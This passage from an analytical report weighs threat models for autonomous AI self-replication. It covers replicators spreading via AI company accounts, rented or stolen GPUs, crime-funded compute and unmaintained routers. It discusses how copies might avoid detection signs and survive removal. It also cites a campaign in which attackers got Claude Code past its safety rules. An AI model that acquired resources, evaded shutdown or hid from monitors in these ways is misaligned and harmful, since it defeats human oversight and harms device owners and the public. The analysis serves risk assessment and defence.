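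Relays can also reach a model through a paid or stolen account with an AI company. Guan and colleagues mention a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which the company's programming agent Claude Code did 80–90% of the attack work after the attackers got around its safety rules. Commercial models can therefore support a serious attack, at least until the provider notices. The provider can monitor requests and close the account, which is impossible with a model on a captured machine. To meet the same threshold as before, a replicator that depended on accounts would have to gain more than one new account, on average, from each account before the provider closed it.

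### Stolen, rented or bought compute

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. An agent can acquire resources without breaking into old machines, and there is a good case that money would help it more than those machines would.

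Air and colleagues put the cost of renting one A100, the type of GPU that ran the smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour. Renting the two H100s that their largest Qwen model needed costs $5 to $8 an hour. In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Rohlf lists ways an agent might earn this money, including freelance work, rewards for reporting software flaws, and crime. Reporting a single flaw can earn tens of thousands of dollars. He puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent roughly 380 A100s for a year at $1.50 an hour each.

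An agent that rents a server avoids the main difficulties of stealing one: finding a vulnerable machine, breaking into it, and keeping other users from noticing that the GPU is busy. GPUs are also sold openly, so an agent with money could pay people to buy and install them.

Renting has its own obstacles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangerous AI capabilities, lists identity checks among the remaining gaps in models' ability to replicate, along with durable installations and realistic security measures. Payments also leave records, and authorities can order a cloud company to disconnect a customer much more easily than they can find the owner of an infected router. Renting hundreds of GPUs would be easier to spot than renting three.

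For an agent with money, rented GPUs look more useful than unmaintained hardware as long as identity checks stay weak. Its survival would depend on its income and on how quickly providers close its accounts, and the age of people's routers would hardly matter. Stolen machines are more attractive to an agent that can't earn money or pass the checks. Guan and colleagues stress that stolen machines cost the attacker nothing, so attacking one can be worthwhile even if it holds no valuable data.

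AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their release rules since METR's publication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it as a threshold for stronger safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. Neither company's rules could stop a replicator built on another developer's open-weight model.

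### Noise, power and detection

Rohlf considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, citing language models' need for GPUs and the decline of internet worms in the 2010s. Attackers had begun saving valuable flaws for quieter operations, and defenders had got better at detecting worms and cutting them off. Faster patching and a greater variety of systems also made it harder for a single exploit to spread.

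Part of this case is now out of date. Rohlf wrote that no existing model could carry out the necessary attacks, but in 2026 several models did so against easy targets. Faster patching doesn't protect unsupported devices, and differences between systems are less of an obstacle to a worm that works out a new attack for each machine. Rohlf's examples of later worms also leave out Mirai. His points about GPUs and noise still apply.

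A replicator produces several signs that security software could look for. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new model-serving programs and network scans. Guan and colleagues say their worm also contacts other machines on unusual ports, adds its own login keys and tries the same passwords on one host after another. An attacker could design a worm to avoid some of these signs.

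Dubber and Lazar reply that defenders often miss even very large transfers. They cite thefts from the health insurer Anthem and from AT&T, among others, in which thieves took hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. These cases show that a 119 GB transfer can go unnoticed, but a replicator has to repeat the transfer for every new GPU host, so defenders have many more chances to detect it than they have with a single theft. If defenders detected and stopped one transfer in ten, each GPU host in the two-host model would gain 0.81 successors instead of 0.9.

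Electricity use is less likely to reveal an AI replicator in a data centre than in a home. A GPU that draws 400 watts all day uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1.40 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nobody is likely to notice that on a data centre's bill, but the owner of a gaming PC may well hear the fans at night or find that games run slowly.

The replicator could draw less attention by working only part of the time, as Dubber and Lazar expect, but this would also slow its spread. A GPU host that is active for two hours a day can make only a twelfth as many attacks as one that is always active, so it would have to survive at least 12 times as long to produce as many successors.

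No one knows how long copies would survive an organised attempt to remove them. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research deals with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. According to The Decoder, Palisade's researchers expect national borders to make removal harder, since their agent moved between countries as easily as within one. The police operations against botnets depended on national court orders, which suggests that this difficulty is real.

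### How AI could change the pool

AI may increase the number of known flaws in old devices. The Decoder reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos already find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, and that open-weight models will probably catch up soon. It doesn't report how many of these flaws are in discontinued products. A flaw in an unsupported router will usually stay unpatched as long as the router is in use.

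The total number of vulnerable unsupported devices can't grow much in this way. In Wang and colleagues' census, 92% of the active unsupported D-Link devices already belonged to a model with at least one known flaw. The number of vulnerable unsupported devices that a single worm can infect may grow more, since an AI worm isn't limited to a fixed list of exploits.

AI can also shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its first use. In the malware that Al Alsadi and colleagues studied, this delay averaged 29 months, though it was much shorter for recent flaws. Guan and colleagues say their prototype can exploit a new flaw within hours. If a router has five years of service left when a flaw becomes public, a 29-month delay leaves attackers about two and a half years to exploit it, while a delay of hours leaves them nearly all five.

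Defenders can use the same abilities. Rohlf expects AI to help them far more than it helps attackers, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own system to find and patch flaws. This could shrink the pool considerably for supported products. Discontinued routers would benefit much less, because someone has to turn each patch into firmware that the router accepts, publish it and get it installed. AI might lower costs enough for makers to support old models longer, but it can't install a patch on a router that can't receive updates.

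If models were smaller, some relays could run them directly. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared past benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models and found that the model size needed for competitive scores had fallen more than tenfold in a year. A tenfold reduction would shrink the 119 GB model in Palisade's tests to about 12 GB, which some gaming PCs could hold. A second would shrink it to 1.2 GB, small enough for a TV box with 2 GB of memory. Even after a third, the weights would take up 119 MB, nearly twice the memory of the 64 MB camera in the earlier comparison.

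Benchmark scores may exaggerate this trend, because they don't measure how well a model handles a long attack. Guan and colleagues found that models small enough for one GPU repeated attacks that had already failed and lost track of passwords they had found. Their software made up for much of this by giving the model technical information when it was needed. If small models can look up what they don't know, the devices that run them may become capable hosts sooner than the models' size suggests.

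The machines that can run AI models today will eventually lose support too. If every machine gets five years of updates and stays in service for seven years on average, 49% will still be running when the updates end under a constant retirement rate, and 67% under the Weibull curve with k = 2. PC owners can often install a newer operating system, but owners of cameras or TV boxes with built-in AI chips may not be able to. Some data-centre GPUs will also pass to second owners, who may monitor them less closely than a cloud company does.

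In the two-host model, unmaintained machines could be excellent or useless hosts, depending on how long a copy survives on them. A copy that produces 0.09 successors a day leaves nine if it lasts 100 days on an unwatched server. If it can't survive a restart, it leaves fewer than 0.1 on a home PC that the owner switches off every night.
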